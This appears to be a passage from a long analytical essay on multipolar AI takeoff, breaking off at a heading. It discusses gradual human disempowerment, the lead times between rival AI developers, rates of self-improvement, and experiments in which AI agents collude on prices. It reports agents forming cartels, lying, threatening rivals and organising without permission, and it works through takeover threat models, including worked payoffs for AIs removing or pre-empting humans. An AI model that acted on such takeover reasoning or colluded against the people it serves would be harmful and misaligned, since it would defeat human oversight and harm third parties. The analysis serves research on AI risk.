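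Even if rivalry among AIs protects humans, governments shouldn't necessarily encourage more companies to build advanced AI. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that more projects would make it harder for humanity to decide not to build dangerous AIs, and harder to detect and disable any that appeared. Greater variety could also make alignment harder, because a method that aligns one AI may not work on a very different one. They are more confident in making failed attacks worse for the attacker and in using AI to find and repair security holes automatically.

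They also recommend keeping AIs uncertain about one another's strength, which favours defence in their model. In a later paper with Salib, Goldstein opposes privacy for AIs, partly because hidden strength makes a settlement harder to reach. The two recommendations conflict because the earlier model leaves out bargaining.

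## The view that human irrelevance makes the number of AIs secondary

Humans can play rival AIs against one another only while humans have something to offer them. The fifth view starts from the possibility that humans will have nothing to offer. If AIs did all the work, ran the governments and fought the wars, people could lose their influence without anyone defeating them. It might then matter little whether one AI or many had replaced them.

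The argument has three premises:

1. Humans have influence over companies and governments because these need their work, consent or defence.
2. Advanced AI removes that need.
3. It does so whether there is one powerful AI, several that cooperate or several that compete.

If all three claims are true, the number of AIs doesn't affect whether humans lose their influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues in detail for the first two. It doesn't argue for the third, and its account relies heavily on competition. Someone could agree with almost everything in the paper and still think the number of AIs matters a lot.

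### Influence that nobody planned

The first of Kulveit and colleagues' six claims is that the economy, the state and other large systems give people a fair amount of what they want, although nothing guarantees this. The second is that people keep these systems serving their interests both deliberately, such as by voting or boycotting a company, and unintentionally, because the systems can't run without human labour and thought.

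A dictator who wants troops to fire on a crowd, for example, has to consider that some of them may refuse because they have relatives in it. His need for the soldiers restrains him even though no law gives them a veto. Armed robots that followed every order would remove this restraint even if no law changed. Kulveit and colleagues think this kind of influence is hard to notice because every society so far has had it.

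The third claim is that AI weakens both kinds of influence when it replaces human labour and thought. The fourth is that some systems already reward things that harm people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively. A company that profits from addictive games could have an AI test thousands of versions to find the most addictive one. The fifth claim is that trouble in one system can spread to the others. The last is that if enough systems drift away from human interests together, people could lose the ability to command resources, affect what happens, and perhaps keep themselves alive.

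Gradual disempowerment could happen even if no AI wanted power or suddenly became much more capable, and even if each AI did exactly what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that aligning individual AIs would not be enough to prevent it.

### The economy

Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy, and for over a century about 60 per cent of the country's output has gone to pay for labour. Most people can buy things only if they earn wages. A café opens where people want coffee and can pay for it. If AIs did the work, the wages would stop, and companies would have less and less reason to make what people want.

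Kulveit and colleagues describe several pressures to replace workers with AI. One is the competition that drives the Production Web. Another is that AI labour is easy to expand, because copying an AI accountant requires only the computers to run it, while training a human one takes years. Employers must also pay minimum wages and social contributions for people, but face few equivalent costs for AIs. Expectations add to the pressure. A student who expects AI to do most legal work in ten years has less reason to study law, and firms have less reason to train her, so the country has fewer good lawyers and needs the AI more.

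Wages could be a poor warning of human irrelevance, because workers might be earning more than ever a few years before nobody wants to hire them. Bales (2025) notes in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* that AI might increase the demand for people to do whatever it can't yet do. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and then collapse before AI has taken over the last tasks.

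People can also lose influence without becoming poorer. Suppose an economy produces 100 this year and people receive 60 of it. Output grows by 30 per cent a year, while human income stays flat after inflation. After t years the human share of output is

60 / (100 × 1.3^t)

After 20 years the economy produces about 19,000 and people still receive 60. Nobody is poorer, but the human share of output has fallen from 60 per cent to about 0.3 per cent. If human income instead grows by 5 per cent a year, it nearly triples in that time, but the human share still falls to about 0.8 per cent.

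In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people might live very well while almost all economic activity served purposes that had nothing to do with them. In absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to meet even their basic needs, because AIs would compete with them for land, energy and raw materials. Suppose a household spends 30 per cent of a fixed income on food, housing and heating, and AI companies bid up their prices by 10 per cent a year. After 13 years these necessities would cost more than the household's entire income, even if films and medical advice had become almost free.

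### Whether owning capital would help

People who own part of an AI economy can live on profits instead of wages. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), Beren Millidge doubts that this would preserve their power. Before the Industrial Revolution, land was the main safe form of wealth. Factories and supply chains were largely new forms of capital, with riskier but much higher returns, and industrialists who started with far less soon became richer than the landowners. If a landowner starts with 100 and earns 4 per cent a year, while a manufacturer starts with 1 and earns 25 per cent, the manufacturer overtakes the landowner in about 25 years. (These values are made up.)

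This is good evidence that old wealth can quickly lose its relative importance, but weaker evidence that its owners will be ruined. A landowner could buy shares in a railway, and one who didn't might still live comfortably. Someone who owned a small part of every company might likewise keep up with an AI economy if the new AI companies sold shares to the public and the courts continued to protect shareholders.

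Most people own too little for this to help them. A commenter on the discussion site LessWrong, responding to *capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, noted that about 7 per cent of American tax returns include rental income, and guessed that a little more than 1 per cent of Americans could easily live on land rents. Everyone else would depend on governments to share out the benefits of ownership.

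### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a population of ideas and habits that compete to spread and that, until now, have all needed human hosts. A way of preserving food spreads partly because it keeps people alive, and a custom that kills most of its followers tends to disappear with them. The Shakers, an American religious sect that forbade sex, depended on converts and orphans for new members and dwindled to a handful. Many harmful ideas have survived for centuries, but the need for living believers has limited how harmful they could be.

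That limit would disappear if AIs could write, choose and pass on ideas among themselves. An early case is Sydney, the moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the stories entered the training data for later models. A few lines of prompting can now make other companies' models behave similarly. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

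People might enjoy the change, since an AI friend or tutor can be far more patient than most people and is available in the middle of the night. Kulveit and colleagues compare the milder outcome to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which have better tools and wider audiences than before but little influence over the countries around them. In a worse outcome, AIs would find irresistible ideas faster than people could learn to be wary of such ideas.

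The cultural part of the argument seems weaker than the economic part. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to say what it would mean for culture to serve human interests, since culture also shapes what people want. For example, it is unclear whether a person who prefers an AI companion has lost something important or found better company.

### The state

Governments need people to pay taxes, serve in the army and staff government offices. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need has helped produce schools, political rights and responsive government. They cite South Korea and Taiwan, whose autocratic governments had to educate people to develop the economy and which later became democracies.

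Proponents of this view cite rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue. A government that doesn't need its citizens' taxes can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite and give less attention to everyone else. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might be in a similar position. If it also had AI police and officials, it would need few people for those jobs, and it might be able to predict protests and stop them before they started. People might also find laws hard to challenge if AIs had drafted them in more detail than any human lawyer could follow.

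Norway is a partial counterexample because it has remained a democracy despite its oil. But it was already a democracy when it found the oil, and it still needs people to run its hospitals and defend its borders. Retired people are another. They do little paid work, yet rich countries spend a lot of money on them. However, they can vote, and younger workers have a reason to support pensions they expect to receive one day. These cases suggest that good institutions can survive when a government stops depending on its people in one way, but they don't show what would happen if it no longer needed them for anything.

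### How one loss speeds the others

One objection is that each system can correct the others. For example, if AI takes people's jobs, voters can tell the government to tax AI companies and give the money to everyone. Kulveit and colleagues think this might help with income but make people more dependent on the state. Citizens who once funded the government would instead live on its payments, which would come from taxes on AI companies. A company that supplied a third of the government's budget could ask for weaker rules, and the government would probably consider the request.

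The tobacco industry used its money this way for decades to influence politicians and public attitudes to smoking. An AI industry could do the same with far more money and better tools of persuasion. People who became fond of their AI companions might also vote against restrictions on them. Economic power would then produce favourable laws and attitudes, which would increase that power.

Critch, who wrote the Production Web story, has become much more worried about this kind of process. In a 2024 essay quoted by Kulveit and colleagues, he estimated a 50 per cent chance that humanity will gradually cede control of the Earth to AI and die out as a result, with most of the risk between 2030 and 2040. His 2021 estimate for a race between cultures was at least 10 per cent. The two estimates cover slightly different events, which may explain part of the increase.

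### Whether people would let it happen

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these accounts make people too passive. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens the danger but almost none that would slow it. But people notice what a technology is doing to them, argue about it and organise. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that the workers AI threatens are often skilled professionals, who may organise better than the Luddites did.

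He also expects people to take different sides. Those whose jobs or investments depend on AI might defend it, and those who lost their livelihoods might try to stop it. Attachment to AI could give people another reason to defend it. In a 2026 experiment by Nozawa and colleagues, young children formed bonds within days with robots that couldn't speak, and turned to them for comfort when their mothers were away. Other people might rebel because they feel an AI is limiting their freedom.

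Countries would probably differ too. The European Union has strong protections for workers, China's government tightly controls companies, and the United States has relied mostly on voluntary rules. Jedlička therefore doubts that disempowerment would happen in the same way and at the same speed everywhere.

Jedlička's own term, "social singularity", means an abrupt change in society that people cause because they expect a technological singularity, a threshold in AI development that would transform society. A bank can fail because its customers expect it to and rush to withdraw their money. Fear of powerful AI might similarly cause a revolt or a ban before the AI existed. Jedlička doesn't claim to know how such an upheaval would turn out. He accepts that present protests are too small to halt AI, and that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order.

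The critique makes a smooth, unopposed decline look unlikely, but it does less to show that the opposition would win. The Luddites failed to keep machines out of the mills. Resistance that depends on withholding work may also come too late. The screenwriters had bargaining power because the studios needed scripts, and a strike against a studio whose AI wrote equally good ones would achieve very little. If wages rise in the early years, many people may see no reason to protest until their protests have lost much of their force.

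Differences between countries offer more hope, because one country could learn from another's mistakes. But a country that kept people in charge would have to withstand competition from countries that didn't.

### Does the number of AIs really not matter?

Competition is one of the main reasons for replacing people with AIs. Two countries, for example, might each choose between keeping people in charge and handing decisions to faster AIs. If both keep people in charge, each gets a payoff of 10. If only one hands over decisions, it outpaces the other and gets 12, while the other gets 4. If both hand over decisions, neither gains an advantage and their people lose influence, so each gets 7. Each country does better by handing over decisions whatever the other does, so both end up with 7. A single government in charge of both countries would keep people in charge, because each country would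 then get 10 instead of 7.

Bales describes the same pressure, starting from the assumption that no single actor dominates. Groups that don't delegate to AI lose out to groups that do, until the most powerful groups have handed over most of their decisions. Kulveit and colleagues quote MacInnes and colleagues, who wrote that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory". Neither account gives much support to the claim that replacement would proceed the same way without rivals.

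Even without competition, a single controller might still replace people. AI officials don't take bribes, build up their own followings or refuse orders on moral grounds, so a ruler without rivals might prefer them. Ordinary people might also hand over decisions to save themselves trouble. In the example above, the single government keeps people in charge only because it values their influence. If a ruler got a payoff of 10 from governing through people and 12 from governing through machines, nothing would stop him from choosing the machines. If the single AI were outside human control, no human would make that choice.

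Bales gives two reasons why a world run by AIs might turn out badly. The first is that AIs serving different companies or countries might waste resources fighting one another, or enrich a few people at everyone else's expense. The second is that AIs might pursue whatever is easy to measure, which could happen as easily with one AI as with many. For example, an AI told to raise national output might do so with industries that poison the rivers.

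The competition that matters is between decision-makers, who need not be AIs. Two companies that rent the same model still compete, and each may dismiss its managers to keep up with the other. A government that runs fifty different models under one chain of command doesn't face that pressure internally. Proponents of the irrelevance argument are therefore right that counting AIs can be misleading, but they go too far if they treat competition as secondary. Later in a takeoff, AIs might own companies or direct them without supervision. The number of AIs would then matter much more directly, because the AIs themselves would be competing.

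The number of competitors also affects what people could do about the problem. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how many important decisions AIs make, requiring human oversight of the most critical ones, taxing AI profits, and developing AI delegates that argue for people's interests. They admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan. Companies and countries have a strong reason to evade rules that would deprive them of many of AI's benefits. If only some countries accept such rules, the most powerful economies may be those where people have the least power. A single world government could adopt the rules without fear of falling behind, but its citizens would have nowhere else to go if it abandoned them.

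The third premise therefore seems too strong as a claim about causes, though it is more plausible as a claim about where the process ends. Once nobody needs human work, consent or defence, people would have little to bargain with, however many AIs there were, unless some of the AIs or their owners cared about people for other reasons.

### Kept, ignored or harmed

Humans could become irrelevant and still survive. In an April 2024 comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Matthew Barnett, a writer on the economics of AI, complained that "disempowerment" was too vague because it could describe a world in which humans receive less than 1 per cent of the income but have a high standard of living. The people in the flat-income example would be in this position after 20 years. Whether that is a catastrophe depends on what one values. Kulveit and colleagues think that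 humanity would lose an enormous amount of potential even if nobody's life got worse, because people could no longer direct resources to the ends they chose. One commenter on Millidge's essay agreed that disempowerment was probably inevitable, but did not think a peaceful version was necessarily bad.

There is also an argument that powerless humans would be safe because AIs would have little reason to attack people who can't threaten them, much as a billionaire has little reason to rob a cleaner. An AI that could become far richer by selling its work would gain little from a violent takeover, and attempting one would be risky. In *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, Barnett expects that no single AI will ever be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. He thinks AIs with their own aims will more likely join society and campaign for legal rights.

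Suppose an economy is worth 1,000 to the AIs that run it. Humans could sabotage 5 of that, the land they live on would be worth another 10, and a war to remove them would cost 20. Removing humans would gain the AIs 15 and cost them 20, so they leave humans alone. As the AIs grow stronger, humans can do less sabotage, but the war also costs less. If it costs only 1, the AIs gain by removing humans for their land, even though humans pose almost no threat. Weakness makes humans easier to remove as well as less dangerous, so it doesn't protect them unless attacking them would harm the AIs in some other way, such as by damaging property law among the AIs.

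The period before humans become irrelevant could be more dangerous than the period after, because people who can still cut off the electricity give the AIs a reason to strike first. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* similarly suggests that killing most people might be the easiest way for a fairly weak AI to win a conflict, but would bring negligible benefit to a very powerful one.

Humans might also die without any attack. The same comment treats climate damage from rapid industrialisation as a serious danger. As in the Production Web, AIs that didn't care about people would have no reason to spend much on preventing such damage. Another comment on *But why would the AI kill us?* puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent rather than 99 per cent. That figure is a personal estimate, but great uncertainty seems reasonable here. Keeping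 humans alive might take only a tiny share of a rich AI economy's resources, but AIs that attach no value to human life would not give up even that.

Irrelevance could also lead to a takeover of the more familiar kind. Bales argues that a society that had already given AIs control of its weapons and most of its important decisions would find it harder to notice an attempted takeover or to agree on a response. The AIs would also need less ability to succeed, since they wouldn't have to defeat an army they already commanded, and a weaker desire for power would be enough to make them think it worth trying.

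The four dangers in the table can therefore overlap, but the number of powerful AIs affects each of them differently.

| Danger | Does the number change the cause? | The speed? | Human welfare? | The remedy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by one AI | Yes. Strong rivals might be able to stop it | Yes. Fear of being overtaken may make an AI attack early | Little after it has won, since its aims then decide | Yes. With rivals, a balance of power is possible; without them, people depend on aligning the leader |
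| Takeover by a coalition | Yes. It takes at least two AIs | Probably. More parties may take longer to agree | Yes, if an aligned member bargains for humans | Yes. People can try to detect secret deals or win over a member |
| War among AIs | Yes. It takes at least two AIs | Yes. Rapid shifts in power can bring it forward | Yes. More fighting may cause more damage | Yes. AIs need treaties that they can verify and enforce |
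| Human irrelevance | Partly. Competition drives replacement, but so do convenience and a ruler's wish for control | Yes. Competitors have less freedom to wait | Partly. Ownership and what the AIs value may matter more | Yes. Competitors need a joint agreement; a single controller needs limits on its power |

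## How long rival AI systems stay close in power

War, deterrence and coalitions among AIs all require at least two AIs of comparable strength. If AI is improving fast enough, two companies could stay the same number of months apart and still end up with AIs of vastly unequal power, as in Bostrom's example of a six-month lead.

### What a four-month lag is worth

Suppose the follower reaches every level of capability four months after the leader. The leader's advantage at any given time is then

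leader's capability / follower's capability = 2^(lag / doubling time)

If capability doubles every four months, a leader four months ahead is twice as capable as the follower. If it doubles every two weeks, the same lead amounts to almost nine doublings, and the leader is about 400 times as capable.

| Capability doubles every | Advantage with a seven-week lag | With a four-month lag | With a seven-month lag |
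|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.1 times | 1.3 times | 1.5 times |
| 4 months | 1.3 times | 2 times | 3.4 times |
| 1 month | 3 times | 16 times | 128 times |
| 2 weeks | 11 times | about 400 times | about 38,000 times |

The calculation assumes that an AI's power is proportional to whatever is doubling, which could greatly overstate or understate the leading AI's advantage. An AI with twice its rival's computing power might win only slightly more of their contests, or it might find a security hole that lets it win the whole conflict.

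The gap between a leader and a follower also depends on what is doubling. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) reports that the computing power used to train leading models has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, and that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result to a third each year. Anthropic informally estimates that improvements made after the main training, such as teaching a model to use tools, have the effect of another threefold increase each year. Together, these gains have the same effect as increasing computing power more than 30-fold a year, or doubling it about every ten weeks. At that rate, a follower four months behind has about a third of the leader's effective computing power.

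A threefold advantage in effective computing power is small compared with the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4. GPT-4 had roughly ten million times the effective computing power of GPT-2, a barely coherent model that OpenAI released about four years earlier. On a logarithmic scale, a threefold advantage covers about 7% of that gap, while a 400-fold advantage covers about 37%.

The calculation also assumes a fixed lag, so that the follower speeds up exactly as the leader did four months earlier. The lag will grow if the leader automates its research in a way the follower can't copy, and it could shrink to almost nothing if the follower steals the leader's model.

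### The leads so far

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models led the index, starting with Claude 3 Opus. Their median time in first place was about seven weeks, and none led for as long as 100 days.

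A company can stay ahead for longer than any of its models does. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days in late 2024 and then lost first place to OpenAI's own o1, which led for another 98. OpenAI was therefore in front for more than six months. On the other hand, Epoch counts any increase in the top score as a change of leader, even one well within the margin of error. By mid-2026 the two leading companies were almost level, with a gap of about six points to the next group:

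| Developer | Highest-scoring model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.3 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 161.0 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 155.1 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | April 2026 | 154.6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.2 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 152.7 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 Beta | April 2026 | 148.9 |

The same two companies still led in September, when Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 first and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second on a different index. Meta was third among developers on that index.

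Open models, whose weights anyone can download, are a little further behind. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) found an average lag of four months since January 2026, up from three months in their organisation's previous estimate. The average gap was 8 points on Epoch's index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart, so judging by points rather than dates might make the lag seem longer than four months.

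The gap between countries is larger. Every model to lead Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American, and Epoch found that Chinese models trailed by 7 months on average, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

Public release dates can understate a company's lead. If one company withholds a new model for six months, another withholds one for two, and they release equally good models on the same day, the first company reached that level four months earlier. According to Understanding AI, a newsletter, OpenAI announced in September 2026 that an unreleased model had solved a famous mathematical problem. No public ranking could have included that model. Release dates can also overstate a lead if the trailing company is the one withholding a model.

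These measurements are evidence that there will be several powerful AIs rather than one, if AI keeps improving at roughly its present rate. They are weaker evidence about a fast takeoff. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, even a seven-week lead is enough to win outright if the leader can prepare an attack in less time.

### Whether AI research speeds itself up

Doubling times will probably not shrink from months to weeks unless AI does much of the work of improving AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines when this process would keep accelerating without more human researchers or computing hardware, which the paper calls self-sustaining acceleration.

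Their model tracks algorithmic efficiency. An algorithm that needs half the computing power to reach the same result is twice as efficient. Higher efficiency affects research directly, because past discoveries can make the next ones easier or harder to find. It also makes AIs more capable, and they can then help with the research. In the simplest version, acceleration sustains itself if

direct effect + (effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on research) > 1

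where each effect is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 per cent. Take made-up values of 0.3 for the direct effect and 0.7 for the effect of efficiency on capability. If a 1 per cent rise in capability speeds up research by 0.8 per cent, the total is 0.86, and each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the last. If it speeds up research by 1.2 per cent, the total is 1.14, and the doublings come faster and faster.

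Cunningham and colleagues estimate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on Epoch's index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual gain has been about 9 per cent per point since developers launched coding agents. Over the 8.6 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, a 9 per cent gain per point would about double research productivity, while a 15 per cent gain would more than triple it. The feedback therefore seems too weak to sustain itself at present, but they find that it has been getting stronger.

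The estimate is very uncertain. It relies on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, and much of the wider evidence consists of developers' own measurements, such as those Anthropic and OpenAI published with their Mythos and GPT-5.6 models. Outsiders still lack basic information, including how much computing power companies use to run AIs that do research. In a note for METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI abilities, two of the economists called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

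Fast progress alone would not show that the threshold had been crossed. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease, to describe whether an improvement's effect grows or fades from one round of development to the next. At 1.1, the effect would grow only 2.6-fold in ten rounds, which could be hard to notice at first. At 0.9, it would fade to about a third in that time, but a company could still progress quickly by buying more chips.

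An acceleration could also run out. If training a model involves two steps that each use 50 hours of computing, and AI can speed up only one of them, training will still take at least 50 hours, so AI can at most double the speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect such imbalances to produce growth spurts. Shortages of data, computing power for experiments, or human judgement could also slow research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research computing in 2024 on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs. A follower that learned which experiments had worked could skip many of the rest, which would help it catch up.

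Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that AI ability can't grow towards infinity by a fixed date, as it does in Bostrom's 18-month example, unless the time taken by each round of self-improvement rapidly approaches zero. Growth could still be faster than exponential. If each new AI takes a month to build, and successive AIs improve on the last by factors of 2, 4, 8 and 16, ability rises about a thousandfold in four months but never becomes infinite. In a July 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Ord said self-improvement probably wouldn't start an intelligence explosion.

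The evidence on feedback so far gives some support to the view that rivals will stay close. If the feedback passes the threshold, a single winner becomes more likely but isn't guaranteed. Rivals that cross the threshold soon after the leader might remain strong enough to resist it, particularly if they can copy its discoveries. The acceleration might also be limited to writing better algorithms, in which case the leader's AIs could become superb at AI research without becoming much better at running factories or fighting wars.

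### What swarms add

A company can also speed up research by running more copies of its AI. This is subject to diminishing returns, because agents duplicate one another's work, wait for one another's results and spend time on messages. Economists often write

rate of progress = constant × (number of workers)^λ

where λ, the "stepping on toes" parameter, is usually between 0 and 1. If λ is 1, a hundred times as many workers make progress a hundred times as fast. Ord puts it between 0.5 and 0.7 for swarms of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is similar to economists' estimates for human teams. At 0.6, a hundredfold increase in agents yields

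100^0.6 ≈ 16

times the progress, so each agent in the swarm contributes about a sixth as much as it would alone. At 0.5 the gain is 10 times, and at 0.7 it is about 25 times.

Diminishing returns to adding agents make an advantage in computing power less valuable, but they also make it harder to compensate for a worse model. If research speed is proportional to the number of agents raised to the power 0.6, a company with ten times as many agents as its rival progresses only about four times as fast, assuming the agents are equally good. But if each of the leader's agents does research four times as fast as each of the follower's, the follower needs about ten times as many agents as the leader to keep up.

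Anthropic's own tests of Claude Opus 5.5, as reported by Understanding AI, show a similar pattern. Going from 1 agent to 10 brought the largest improvement, and adding more helped much less. With a two-hour limit, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time. In these tests, larger groups mostly got the same result sooner, which could be a decisive advantage in a takeoff.

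OpenAI used 10,000 agents for the mathematical problem it announced in September. Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent AI there, said the company didn't know whether 1,000 would have done nearly as well, because the comparison was too expensive to run. He gave most of the credit to the underlying model: "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent." Brown doubted that swarms would make AI research a hundred times faster soon, but he didn't rule out a threefold speedup.

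Researchers at Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley, found a larger benefit in September 2026. On some benchmarks, their teams of agents scored higher than a single agent that had plenty of time and computing power, and on one task only the team ever finished. Teams helped most on long tasks where the agents could check their progress. AI research often involves such tasks, so Ord's range may be too low for it, but the result covers only a few tasks.

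Other experiments found no such benefit. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen* (2026), a single agent and a team with divided roles each completed 73.9 per cent of 134 simulated household tasks, though the team used two to three times as much computing. *AgentWorld* (2026) tested groups of agents on tasks such as building and trading. Even with the best model, less than a third of the agents' actions contributed to success.

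The disagreement arises partly because researchers choose different tasks and equalise computing power in different ways. *PACE* (2026) describes a question-answering study in which debating agents beat a single agent when both had so little room to reason that their reasoning was cut short. With ten times as much room or more, the single agent did slightly better. Results like these may not apply to thousands of agents that a company has trained to work together.

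If swarms of AI agents mainly make work faster, they favour the company with the most computing power, though its advantage is less than proportional to its share of the chips. How many winners there are depends partly on whether rivals have enough computing power to run swarms too. A rival with a good open model and a tenth of the leader's chips might stay fairly close, but one with a hundredth would probably fall behind.

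### A lasting lead without a sudden takeoff

A leader could also pull away over many years by growing richer. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) modelled two rival economies, one of which gets advanced AI first. The leader has a decisive economic advantage if its gains produce further gains, so that the income gap keeps widening and the follower has no realistic way to restore the balance in time.

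The model tracks gaps in the quality of the two sides' AI, in how widely they use it, and in their hardware. Rivals copy technology and build data centres, which tends to close these gaps. But better AI is useful in more jobs, and wider use provides experience that improves the AI. If neither the quality gap nor the use gap grows by itself, and hardware is plentiful, an initial lead keeps widening when

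effect of quality on use × effect of use on quality > rate at which the quality gap closes × rate at which the use gap closes

If each gap would close at 20 per cent a year on its own, the right-hand side is 0.04. The left-hand side is 0.01 when the effects are 0.1 each, so the follower catches up, and 0.09 when they are 0.3 each, so the leader pulls away. When hardware is scarce, the leader can instead spend its extra income on data centres, use more AI, and earn still more.

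Sytsma simulated 20 years of competition between a leader and a follower under thousands of combinations of assumptions, giving the leader a head start of 3 to 24 months. The two converged in only about a fifth of the runs, whatever the head start. A longer head start mainly made the divergence more severe. When investment responded quickly to higher productivity, the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower in 46 per cent of runs with a 3-month head start and 62 per cent with a 24-month one.

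These percentages are not probabilities, because they depend on the ranges Sytsma chose. He assumed that the quality gap, left to itself, could shrink by up to about 30 per cent a year or grow by up to about 50 per cent, with every rate in that range equally likely. The gap therefore grew by itself in about five-eighths of the runs, and under his equations all of those had to diverge. A little under half of the remaining runs also diverged. This suggests that a lead can last without self-improving AI but usually does not become overwhelming. In 96 per cent of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, the quality gap grew by itself. Where the two sides diverged without reaching a hundredfold gap, the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer after 20 years.

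The slower path also leaves more time to respond. Sytsma tested what happens if the follower starts to restrict the leader's chips, supply chains and research once the leader is five times as rich. Medium-strength restrictions prevented a hundredfold gap in about two-thirds of cases without self-reinforcing technology, but in only 6 per cent of cases with it. He doesn't claim that an economic advantage must be permanent, or that it lets the leader coerce others.

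The model also assumes that AI can do all human work and that its owners can control it. The model has only two sides, so it can't show how many powerful AIs each would have. One country could become a hundred times as rich as its rival while several of its own companies remained seven weeks apart. The world might then have one dominant country but several powerful AIs, whose dealings with one another would still matter a great deal.

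## Whether AI agents cooperate, collude or fight

If several AIs remain similarly powerful, the outcome of a takeoff depends on how they treat one another. The best evidence comes from 2026, when two developers published experiments on groups of agents and outside researchers examined two incidents in which OpenAI's agents organised themselves without permission. In these cases the agents colluded, sabotaged one another, made peace, reported cheating and attacked a company together. Their behaviour depended a good deal on what they stood to gain and which model they ran.

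### Collusion on prices

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a simulated market with three to eight agents as sellers. Each agent aimed to maximise its own profit and paid the same wholesale price of 10. In the textbook version of this game, buyers go to the cheapest seller, so competitors undercut one another until the price is barely above 10.

When the sellers had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed every direct means of communication, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public board of listings. Matching prices are weaker evidence of collusion than an explicit agreement, because fierce competitors also end up charging the same price. The important measure is how far the price stays above 10,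 which Anthropic doesn't report.

A cartel is harder to hold together when it has more members. Suppose a high price earns the sellers 120 a round in total, which n sellers share equally. A seller that undercuts the others slightly takes almost the whole 120 for one round, and then a price war leaves everyone with nothing. If a seller values each round's profit at a fraction d of the round before, it does better to keep its price high when

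(120 / n) / (1 − d) > 120

so d must be above 1 − 1/n. Three sellers need a d above about 0.67, and eight need one above 0.875. Patient sellers can therefore sustain even a fairly large cartel, and a public board helps them because it exposes anyone who undercuts.

Much simpler programs can do this too. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 study by Calvano and colleagues in which pricing algorithms learned to charge more than the competitive price without explicit communication. The German petrol stations whose margins rose may be a real-market example. The main difference is that language-model agents can propose a deal in plain words and reach one within a few rounds.

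Collusion in these markets hurts the customers, who have no say in the prices and nothing to offer a seller for undercutting the others. Humans who can't affect a bargain between AIs would be in much the same position. The pricing game is therefore good evidence that agents with separate interests can form a coalition at a third party's expense without merging or reading one another's code. But the game also made collusion easy, because no regulator was watching and no seller could use its profits to destroy the others, as a fast-growing AI might.

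Training can make a large difference to how AI agents behave. In Vending-Bench Arena, a test in which AI agents run competing vending businesses, Anthropic's Claude models lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused refunds. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that Anthropic blamed training in business tasks and training meant to make Claude resist hostile agents. When Anthropic left both out of the training of Claude Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. Capable agents therefore do not inevitably form cartels, but a company that wants its agents to make money will be tempted to train them in ways that encourage collusion.

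Researchers often look for collusion by having a language model read the agents' messages, which fails if the agents collude without sending messages. *Colosseum* (2026) instead measures how far a group's result falls short of what it could have achieved. Its tests include software projects, scheduling meetings and allocating patients within a hospital. Suppose, for illustration, that a hospital's agents could place 100 patients a day, but two of them favour each other's wards and only 85 patients get a bed. The shortfall is 15 patients, whatever the two agents wrote to each other. This method requires knowing the best possible result, which people might not know in a takeoff.

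### Copies that make the same choice

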